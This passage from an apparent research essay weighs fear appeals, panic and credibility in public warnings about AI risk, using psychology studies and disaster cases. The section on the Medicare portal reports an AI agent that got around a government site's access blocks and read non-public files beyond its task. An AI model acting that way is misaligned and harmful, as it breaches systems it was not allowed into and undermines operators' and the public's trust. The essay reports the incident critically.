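| Asking for a repeated act | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| About the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
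| Strong fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

An effect of 0.29 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, about 61 in 100 people who received the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average, rather than the 50 expected if the message had no effect. The 0.29 is an average, and results varied between samples by much more than chance would explain.

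The last row of the table, which bears most directly on restraint, shows that messages depicting strong fear persuaded people no better than those depicting moderate fear. Earlier syntheses had favoured the stronger message. Tannenbaum and colleagues used only studies that compared at least three levels of fear, because one team's moderate fear may be another's low fear. With 21 samples, the interval is wide. Still, there is no good evidence that a vivid account of how they would die will further persuade people who have already been told AI could kill them. Toning down such an account may not make a warning much less persuasive.

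In the 71 samples where experimenters asked people how afraid they felt, the messages also raised fear by one standard deviation but shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by only 0.30 standard deviations. These figures don't give a ratio of harm to benefit, because a standard deviation of fear doesn't matter exactly as much as one of persuasion. But they suggest that speakers should not assume they have persuaded an audience because they have frightened it.

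Messages that stressed only the severity of a harm changed attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour (an interval of −0.08 to 0.42). Messages that also stressed the reader's own risk did change behaviour (0.24 to 0.63). Warnings about AI tend to emphasise severity heavily. Extinction would include every reader, but a reader can agree that everyone might die without feeling personally at risk.

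### The dispute over efficacy

Tannenbaum and colleagues concluded that fear appeals work with or without a statement about efficacy, though better with one, and that nobody has identified circumstances in which they backfire. Other psychologists think this is badly wrong. Peters, Ruiter and Kok had argued in 2013 that most of the experiments can't test Witte's theory at all. The theory is about how threat and efficacy combine, so a proper test needs four groups, one for each combination of high or low threat with high or low efficacy. It should also record both what people say they will do and what they do afterwards.

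Only six studies met these conditions. In them, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (an effect of 0.71).

The figure of 0.21 for messages without an efficacy statement does not necessarily contradict this, because such messages may still reach people who already feel able to protect themselves. Someone who sees an alarming advertisement about tetanus, for example, already knows that there is a vaccine and where to get it. The 0.21 is therefore an average across confident and helpless audiences, and the effect on the helpless ones could be zero or negative. It also combines effects on attitudes with effects on behaviour, which is harder to change.

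Experiments that varied efficacy directly had mixed results. In a 2009 test of anti-smoking messages by Wong and Cappella, the threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). Each comparison included nearly 280 people. In a smaller experiment the same year, Ordoñana and colleagues found that the threat had almost the same effect without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52).

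So the disagreement is partly about whether to trust 248 samples of uneven relevance or six that fit the theory. The six are the better guide to what happens when people feel helpless, because they isolate that case, but with so few studies, one or two unusual ones could sway the result. Tannenbaum and colleagues also admit a weakness in their own analysis. Experimenters did not assign efficacy statements at random across the 248 samples, so messages with and without them may differ in other ways.

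Kok and colleagues criticized fear appeals again in 2018. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published commentaries on their article and notes that public bodies are also divided, with the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favouring fear appeals and the Drug Free Action Alliance thinking they don't work. The exchange led both camps to agree that threats do little for people who don't believe they can act, but they still disagree about whether such messages merely fail or do harm. There is at least one case of harm. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes a study by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children, meant to encourage vaccination, strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

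### Messages about climate change

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because no individual can remove the danger by changing a habit. In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported that frightening climate images caught people's attention and made the subject seem important, but also tended to make it feel remote and leave people feeling powerless. Images connected with everyday life made people feel more able to help. These findings fit Witte's model, although people who feel powerless when they see a picture may not go on to do less about the climate.

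In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and a large group of colleagues compared several ways of encouraging climate action in dozens of countries. A gloomy message did more than any alternative to make people willing to share climate information, but nothing the researchers tried made people work harder at a tedious task that paid for planting trees. This suggests there is some reason to make a warning about AI frightening if the goal is for people to pass it on, but much less if the goal is to get hours of effort from them.

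### Experiments on AI warnings

One argument for restraint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. According to DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, three online experiments with over 10,000 participants from the United States and Britain examined how different portrayals of AI's risks affect people's views. Concern about present problems stayed high even among people who had just read dramatic warnings. In a statement from the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be a choice between immediate and future dangers.

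Announcing the result, Hoes wrote that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job loss ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, objects to the phrase but argues that it makes the finding more credible, since someone who uses it was unlikely to be hoping for a result that supported the doomsayers. That seems fair. But the experiments measured what individuals worry about, and it may be easier for a person to worry about several risks than for a newspaper to fit them all on its front page or a parliament to find time for them. An editor who runs a story on extinction may still drop one on biased hiring software.

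In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI people find most compelling. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to get the public to act on AI risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans online, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each.

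Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about children also scored very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, while those about inequality, mental health and existential risk scored low, with existential risk lowest. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

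The method forces people to choose, which is useful for a campaigner who can place only one advertisement, but a message can lose every comparison and still worry people. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. A similar share were concerned about AI's effect on relationships (60 per cent) and on jobs (57 per cent) in the foundation's own survey of five countries. People apparently do worry about loss of control when asked about it, even though they rank other concerns higher when they have to choose.

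Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for the low score. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. The 2015 synthesis also casts doubt on the first explanation, because it tested three predictions from the same theory about messages that mention death and found support for none of them. (Same-day effects were smaller when a message mentioned death, at 0.16 against 0.34, but the intervals overlapped, and the difference was reversed in the few samples measured one to 14 days later.) Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet they scored higher than extinction.

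The lack of personal connection is the more plausible explanation. It would mean that many people respond like the nurse who shrugs because the story reminds them of a film, not like the one who is too frightened to keep reading. Saying less might help if people reject warnings for being too frightening, but a milder warning will do no better if they reject them because the danger doesn't feel real. The survey can't show which explanation is right, since respondents chose between messages and did not report how afraid they were. But on jobs and children, messages that stressed risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or told an emotional story, so the survey gives little support to the view that campaigners should avoid alarm altogether.

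Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking first about jobs, children and relationships, and using the resulting pressure to win safety tests, independent audits and liability rules that would also help against catastrophe. The speaker would then be discussing a less frightening risk than the one that worries them most, as XiXiDu did when he promoted the Singularity Institute to strangers, and for much the same reason. This is honest if the speaker also cares about the nearer harms. But it might fail, because the team warns that politicians could stop at age limits for chatbots, and people in its focus groups who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter, since they thought it was up to them to retrain.

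*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read articles about AI safety. The experts mostly liked the articles, especially an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Afterwards they were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to think researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to rule out chance.

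The Harvard event in March 2026 had a larger effect. It combined a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a two-sided conversation and audience questions, and 89 people answered the same survey before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The share who thought preventing it should be a global priority had little room to rise, and went from 93 to 96 per cent. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20 per cent lowered them.

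The attendees had chosen to come, no comparison group heard a different talk, and the second survey was taken soon after the talks. The difference between newcomers and experts is still suggestive. Newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or they may have been less able to spot weak arguments. The survey results fit both explanations. In either case, speakers can sway beginners more easily, so they have more reason to be careful about what they claim when addressing them.

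These four tests measured concern, preference or belief. The question about global priorities came closest to measuring support for a policy. To learn whether a warning about AI gets people to act, researchers would have to count letters, signatures or donations afterwards. Trippenbach and colleagues call for such studies.

### How far the results carry over to AI

In the 2015 synthesis, 202 of the 245 samples that the researchers could classify by topic concerned health, and 194 of the 244 they could classify by timing measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. Someone who follows the news, by contrast, may have heard the same claim about AI every few weeks for three years, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether she has become more determined, more anxious or bored.

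Stated intentions are also poor evidence of action. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020, and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured behaviour, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

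The largest gap concerns what the hearer can do. A smoker who quits lowers his own risk of cancer whether or not anyone else quits. A citizen who writes to her representative about AI lowers her risk only if many others write as well, governments respond and companies obey. She may know how to write a letter but doubt that it would help. In Witte's terms she then lacks efficacy, and the six studies that tested threat and efficacy together suggest that frightening her more would be pointless. Very few experiments have examined threats to a whole society. One, by Powell in 1965, compared threats to the listener, to his family and to the nation. The threat to the family had a large effect (0.84) and the threat to the nation had none (0.01), but each comparison included only two dozen or so men, so these results are very weak evidence.

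Fear appeals work better when they ask for a single act, which favours warnings about AI, because signing a petition or voting for a candidate is much easier than giving up cigarettes. Frightening messages about collective dangers also have a precedent. Trippenbach and colleagues count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, among the productions that succeeded in mobilising the public, even though its viewers had no more individual control over missiles than people now have over AI. They attribute its success to the fact that everyone knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki and millions remembered the bombing of other cities. Warnings about AI can't draw on similar memories, because AI has not yet done comparable harm to any city.

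Efficacy also varies widely between listeners. A legislator may be able to do a lot in response to a message that the nurse can do nothing about, and so may an engineer at an AI company who can refuse to approve a release. Researchers have mostly tested AI warnings on the general public, where Witte's model predicts the weakest results.

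## Withholding warnings to prevent panic

Officials who hold back a warning usually worry about how frightened crowds will behave, and they can't learn much about that from experiments on people who read messages alone. They argue, roughly, that frightened people trample one another or strip the shops whether or not the danger is real. If the danger turns out not to be real, the warning will have caused the only harm. So they think it is better to reassure people now and tell them the rest once the facts are certain.

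Clarke (2002) writes in *Panic* that during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, representatives of the company that ran the plant hid the accident's severity from the public and even from government officials, hoping to reduce "panic and concern".

The argument for withholding warnings to prevent panic is also an argument for telling people that they are safe. That is a claim about the danger, and it needs evidence just as an alarming claim does.

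### How often people panic

Lee Clarke, an American sociologist, reviewed about fifty years of disaster research and concluded that people rarely panic, in the sense of feeling fear that drives them to hurt themselves or others. Enrico Quarantelli, a co-founder of the Disaster Research Center in the United States, told him that nearly 700 field studies had turned up only a very few marginal cases of panic. American researchers who studied the bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War also found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

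One of Clarke's examples is the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky, which killed 165 people. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits when the staff told them to leave. Most queued calmly at the two side doors. Once smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not fight their way past weaker people. Clarke thinks more of them would have escaped if they had felt some alarm sooner.

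Clarke admits that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how rare panic is. In a later article, *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003), he calls it "quite rare at least in the United States", which leaves open how common it is elsewhere. Its rarity also depends on the definition, since an observer who counted any screaming and pushing as panic would have found some at the Supper Club.

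According to Quarantelli, people are most likely to panic, fleeing without regard for others, when a threat is immediate, the way out seems to be closing, and they feel both powerless and alone. Buildings and police can create these conditions. In Ghana in 2001, police fired tear gas into a football crowd of about 30,000 while the exits were locked, and about 130 people died.

A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe in ten years creates almost none of these conditions, because its readers have time to talk to their friends and are not competing for an exit. This research does not support Tim Tyler's 2010 prediction that some converts would turn to violence and looting. But the studies cover fires, floods and earthquakes, which last hours or days, so they provide little evidence about what an isolated person might do after years of believing that the world is about to end.

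### Bank runs and hoarding

Some harmful reactions to bad news are sensible choices rather than panic. Before 2000, when many people expected computers to fail, Alan Greenspan, the head of the American central bank, worried that people would rush to withdraw their money from banks. Suppose a bank owes £1,000 to each of 100 depositors but can raise only £80,000 at short notice, because it has lent out most of the money and would have to sell the loans cheaply. The first 80 people in the queue get all their money and the last 20 get nothing. A depositor who sees the queue forming is sensible to join it, even if she thought the bank was sound that morning.

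The official's argument is stronger here, since a warning can start a run on a bank that would otherwise have survived. But reassurance doesn't reliably stop a run. In September 2007 the BBC reported that the British bank Northern Rock had asked for emergency support, and customers queued for days although the regulator said the bank was solvent. The queues ended after the government guaranteed deposits, because customers no longer had a reason to withdraw their money before others did.

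Hoarding works in much the same way. If half of a shop's customers normally buy toilet paper in a given week and the other half decide to buy some too, the shelves will empty even if nobody takes more than one packet. Reicher, Stott and Drury argue in *The truth about panic*, an article from early in the coronavirus pandemic, that talk of panic is itself harmful, because people who hear that everyone else is panicking conclude that they can't rely on one another.

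Some news about AI could set off this kind of reaction. If an AI system found a flaw that let anyone empty accounts at a particular bank, publishing the flaw before the bank had repaired it would be reckless. Security researchers usually handle this problem by telling the owner of the faulty system straight away and the public later.

### Officials' view of the public

People responsible for public safety tend to expect more panic than occurs. The psychologist John Drury and his colleagues surveyed police officers, safety professionals, stewards at sports events and members of the public. Respondents believed in mass panic and civil disorder, but they did not think that people in emergencies are helpless, and they agreed that crowds are resilient.

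The belief that the public will panic can lead to deaths. Kathleen Tierney, an American sociologist, studied the response to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. News media exaggerated the extent of looting and violence. The mayor ordered much of the police force to stop searching for survivors and go after looters, while people were still waiting for rescue. Tierney uses the term "elite panic" for this fear of the public among those in charge.

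In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) argue that leaders can cause panic in others, as well as fear it or panic themselves. They draw partly on their own research into the 2001 anthrax attacks, but call their argument "evocative, not definitive". That caution is fair, because we can't tell from a list of bad decisions how often officials judge the public correctly.

### Reassurance about British beef

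In late 1986, British government vets identified a new, fatal brain disease in cattle, bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE). A working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if it was wrong. That November, the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

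In May 1990, news broke that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could pass to other species. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras, and the chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat British beef safely. On 20 March 1996, the health secretary told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease in humans, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people in Britain.

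The judge Lord Phillips led a two-and-a-half-year inquiry into Britain's handling of mad cow disease, which reported in October 2000. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, the inquiry found that ministers and officials had not deliberately lied. They had wanted to prevent consumer panic and protect beef exports, and their campaign of reassurance "was a mistake". The Independent quotes the inquiry as saying that many officials could see the risk objectively, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

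The officials had some excuse, because their scientific advisers had called the danger most unlikely, but they left out the second half of that advice when they spoke to the public. The omission may also have weakened the safety measures. In 1995, inspectors found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had left slaughterhouses, and workers who had heard for years that beef was safe had little reason to be careful. Reassurance didn't save the industry either. Beef sales collapsed in 1996 and the European Union banned British exports, though the frightened public mostly just bought other meat.

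The inquiry's lesson was that "uncertainty can justify action", which contradicts the advice to wait until the facts are certain.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

In the first months of 2009, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, was predicting larger ones from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists don't accept. He had just frightened the nearby town of Sulmona with a false alarm. On 30 March Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a regional politician by telephone that he was sending the country's leading experts to meet in L'Aquila. Investigators in another case recorded the call, and the recording became public in 2012. In it, he described the meeting as a media operation to calm people down.

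The experts met for about an hour on 31 March. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, the head of the national geophysics institute, considered a large earthquake unlikely but said nobody could rule one out. That day Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, said in a television interview that according to scientists there was no danger, because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

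The claim that small tremors use up the energy of a large earthquake was wrong. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about as much energy as 2,800 magnitude 4 earthquakes, and a cluster of small tremors slightly raises the chance of a large one.

At 3.32 a.m. on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Two tremors had shaken L'Aquila a few hours earlier. Many families there customarily went outdoors after a strong tremor, but bereaved relatives later testified that victims had stayed inside because of what the authorities had told them.

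In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge found that they had assessed the risk superficially and falsely reassured the residents, though many newspapers reported that Italy had punished scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It held De Bernardinis responsible for the reassurance and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

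The appeal court's distinction seems right, since "unlikely, but nobody can rule it out" was a fair summary of the science and "no danger" was not. But the experts knew that frightened people were waiting to hear from them, and they let an official speak instead. They could have told residents that a large earthquake was unlikely that week and that anyone in an old house who felt unsafe might reasonably sleep elsewhere. If no earthquake had come, some people would have had a few uncomfortable nights.

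### The swine flu campaign of 1976

American health authorities chose to warn the public about a possible swine flu pandemic in 1976. That February, a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a swine flu virus that seemed to be related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that it had infected about 200 others. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American, and vaccinations began on 1 October.

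The virus never spread beyond the base. Meanwhile, doctors noticed that a few vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that most patients recover from, and the government halted the campaign on 16 December. By then more than 40 million people had received the vaccine. The vaccine had caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 in total.

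The health secretary asked two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. Their 1978 report criticised experts' overconfidence in theories based on very little evidence. The advisers had not given Ford a probability to weigh against the costs. They had also treated making and injecting the vaccine as a single decision, although the government could have stored the doses until a second outbreak appeared.

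The 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign is a good reason to separate warnings from drastic, irreversible action, but not to withhold them, because the vaccine caused the harm and public alarm caused very little. About four in five Americans did not get vaccinated, even after the president told them of the danger.

### Why scientists may understate a danger

Officials rely on scientists to tell them how bad a danger might be, and scientists can understate it too. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues compared the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, with what happened next. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Temperatures stayed in the upper part of the projected range. The IPCC's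 first report, in 1990, predicted too much warming, but later reports were mostly either right or too low.

Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and trace it to habits that usually serve science well. Scientists prize restraint and detachment, so they demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one, and they think less of colleagues who sound emotional. Their statistical conventions are also stricter about reporting an effect that doesn't exist than about missing a real one.

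Outside attacks also make scientists more cautious about issuing warnings. In February 1992, NASA warned that a hole might open in the ozone layer over the Arctic that spring. The late winter turned out warmer than expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said that it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses about the climate were often more pessimistic than what the IPCC published. Political pressure can't fully explain this caution, though, since geologists also resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, and no industry had a stake in that.

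RealClimate (2019), a website run by climate scientists, questions this explanation and argues that the examples reveal a preference for what scientists can calculate over what they can only describe. The IPCC's 2007 report fits RealClimate's account well. It projected a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 but left out any future acceleration in the flow of polar ice, because the models of it were unreliable. Some individual estimates soon afterwards were as high as two metres. If RealClimate is right, scientists would leave out good news just as readily when they could not calculate it. The few overlapping studies that Brysse and colleagues used can't settle which explanation is better, but a reader who took the 2007 range as complete would have underestimated the danger either way. *Reticence, Accuracy and Efficacy* (Oreskes and Lewandowsky, 2015) makes the related argument that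 reticence is not only a matter of style.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers, but AI Impacts has surveyed their forecasts of progress. In the 2022 round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by about 2060. That date moved to 2047 in the 2023 round and 2042 in the next. Unbiased forecasts should move later about as often as earlier, so these may have been too cautious. But three rounds are very few, and the forecasts concern the speed of progress rather than harm.

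Public statements could understate AI risk, because some researchers have feared a public backlash, or overstate it, because AI companies may profit from alarm. A researcher could test whether AI scientists are holding back by asking them for confidential estimates of the risk and comparing these with their public statements.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up medical spending in an internal test hacked into an Australian government website. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, used the site to publish statistics. The agent got around the site's blocks and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events from documents the government later tabled in parliament.

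| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

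OpenAI therefore knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave the same reason to a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the response "was not good enough" and that OpenAI had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He did not say that the company had feared alarm or panic.

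The case therefore bears on the advice to wait for certainty, but not on the fear of panic. Waiting makes sense when an early message could do harm, and it is hard to see what harm a private message to a few security staff could have done. They needed to know only that their site had a hole in it, not why the agent had broken in, and they closed the hole within five days of the email. Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have been discovered.

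OpenAI can fairly say that the incident was hard to find, since its review covered billions of agent runs, and it has now notified more than 100 organisations of similar incidents. The difficulty of the search helps explain the delay before 12 August, but not the further four weeks.

Slow disclosure is also common outside AI. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025. In 71 per cent of cases, the agency took at least 50 days to report the breach after learning of it. These were reports to a regulator, not warnings to the owner of an insecure system, so they don't excuse OpenAI's delay. But they make it less likely that the delay had a cause specific to AI companies.

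The Australian government also wanted some control over the timing. On 18 September the security chief of Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. The government announced the breach the following week. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, says it is "important to reassure the Australian public" that the impact was relatively minor. Unlike Gummer, he disclosed the problem and announced an investigation while offering reassurance, and OpenAI's finding about patients' records supported his claim.

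But when the investigation was only beginning, Marles also said that the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared entirely normal. One of them belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. According to the later reconstruction, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute just before it turned to Medicare.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the inquiry that his company would notify the Australian authorities of any such incident within days. The government is considering a law that would require AI companies to report such incidents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome one. To prevent another delay like this, the law would have to require a first report before the company finishes investigating. Otherwise, a company could keep putting off its report by saying that it is still checking.

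## Whether frightening claims cost the speaker credibility

People who warn of a danger may look foolish if the harm never arrives, just as people who wrongly tell the public it is safe look foolish once it does. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone therefore has a strategic reason for restraint, apart from any wish to spare people distress or prevent panic. If a frightening claim makes the speaker sound like a crank, the audience may stop listening before hearing other claims it would have accepted.

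### The argument from credibility

*Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), by a graduate student in mathematics who posted on LessWrong, argues that people think less of anyone who makes a claim they find incredible. On this view, if they know that the speaker also campaigns to prevent human extinction, some of their dislike spreads to the campaign, and other people then avoid the subject so that nobody associates them with such claims. This happens whether or not the claim is true, so a speaker could make a catastrophe more likely by telling the truth.

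The student's example was Yudkowsky, who had said that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety" and another would have the job of recognising the next Yudkowsky. The student knew clever people who had dismissed the whole subject after hearing remarks like this. But the remark is about Yudkowsky's own importance and doesn't forecast anything frightening. Such dismissals are a good reason for speakers to be modest but a weaker reason to hold back warnings, since anyone can predict a catastrophe without claiming to be one of the few people who can prevent it.

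The student thought that donations to the Singularity Institute were doing more harm than good. Carl Shulman disagreed, believing that the institute's work helped the cause more than its reputation hurt it. The student answered that even if Shulman was right, donors would do better to withhold their money and promise it on condition that the institute's staff took great care to avoid incredible claims. Michael Vassar, who then led the institute, apparently replied that people put off by such claims were too irrational to be much help. That seems wrong, because a legislator doesn't have to be an exceptional reasoner to vote for a safety law.

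One of the first commenters was a newcomer whom Yudkowsky's writings had persuaded to take the danger more seriously. He agreed that the site put outsiders off, but his worst example was the treatment of Roko, which he called an "extreme PR disaster". Another reader said the affair had made him think the institute was less likely to succeed. The damage here came largely from an attempt to suppress a frightening idea.

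In February 2014 the student added a note to the post saying that his picture of the institute had been somewhat unrepresentative. He still thought his concerns were legitimate, but said they had mattered less than he had supposed and no longer applied to the institute. He thus withdrew most of his complaint about the institute but not his general argument, for which his acquaintances were the only evidence.

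Testing the argument requires counting both the people a speaker convinces and the people the speaker puts off, and nobody in the 2010 discussion had those figures. Suppose a blunt talk to 100 people convinces 15 and makes 10 unwilling to hear about AI again, while a cautious talk convinces 6 and puts off 2. The blunt talk has a net gain of 5 people and the cautious talk 4, but the blunt talk would fall behind if it put off two more.

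### Crying wolf about AI

A speaker can also lose credibility later, if the predicted harm doesn't happen. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and famous AI scientists warned of extinction. Some people who shared their concern worried that the campaign had succeeded too soon. They feared that if dangerous AI was still decades away, by 2028 the public would have seen many useful products and some ordinary harms but no catastrophe. The warnings would then look silly just as the real danger was beginning.

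Speakers could lose credibility even if their warnings were accurate. If the chance of a catastrophe is 2 per cent a year, there is about an 82 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one (0.98 to the power of 10). People who had stated the risk correctly would therefore probably look wrong for the whole decade.

The remedy proposed in 2023 was that speakers should say that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive and that it may well take more than ten years, and then explain why the work has to start now. Speakers who follow this advice still give the warning, and they give it more accurately. The advice has little downside, except that the warning may sound less urgent.

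One reply was that AI would keep doing impressive things, so few people in 2033 would think the warnings of 2023 had been foolish. Someone else objected that if people saw AI doing impressive things without hurting them, they would conclude that it was safe and that the worriers had held up something wonderful. Events so far give both arguments some support. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast announcement from March, describes how people had begun using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties, and had stopped talking about the end of the world. Six months later, after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, newspapers were again asking whether AI could kill everyone. The warnings of 2023 evidently didn't stop editors from returning to the subject, though readers may have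 found the warnings less believable the second time.

### Evidence from sirens and tornado warnings

Carnation, Washington, a town of about 2,000 people, lies below a dam. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* reports that in July 2020 a maintenance crew accidentally set off a siren warning that the dam had failed, and residents fled or waited to drown until they learned of the mistake. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. The mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground each time, and eventually nobody else came. One resident said she would now wait to see whether an alarm was real, although she knew that waiting was probably a mistake.

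In the cry-wolf effect, false alarms lead people to ignore true ones. In laboratory experiments, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened people with painful shocks and then cancelled them, and he found that each false alarm made the warnings less credible. Forecasts of real storms are a better test than these experiments or Carnation's siren, because a laboratory shock is a minor threat and the siren gave repeated false alarms but never a true one.

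About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the area and period they cover. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 across areas with different shares of false alarms. They estimated that areas where this share was one standard deviation higher would have 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries, other things being equal. The effect is large, but the evidence is indirect because they did not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning.

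Simmons and Sutter found that earlier tornado warnings and fewer false alarms affected casualties about equally. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse. The harm from false alarms therefore doesn't imply that forecasters should warn less. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have since raised their threshold for issuing a warning. They now give fewer false alarms, but miss more storms and leave people less time to take cover.

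Later studies disagree about how strong the cry-wolf effect is. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) note that most earlier research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no such effect. They questioned people within a month of a storm and found that those in counties with a higher share of false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter. But people's impressions of how often their local alarms were false were unrelated to the actual rate. False alarms seem unlikely to make people complacent without their noticing, so something else about those counties may explain part of the result.

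*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States about tornado warnings and found no cry-wolf effect. On average, nearly 90 per cent of warnings in respondents' counties were false alarms, but respondents who estimated the share put it at 39 per cent on average. The actual share did not predict whether respondents had taken protective action, and those who believed false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have done so. When a warning came to nothing, relief and gratitude rose more than any other feeling, and 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen next time. Respondents reported their own behaviour, so they may have made it sound better than it was.

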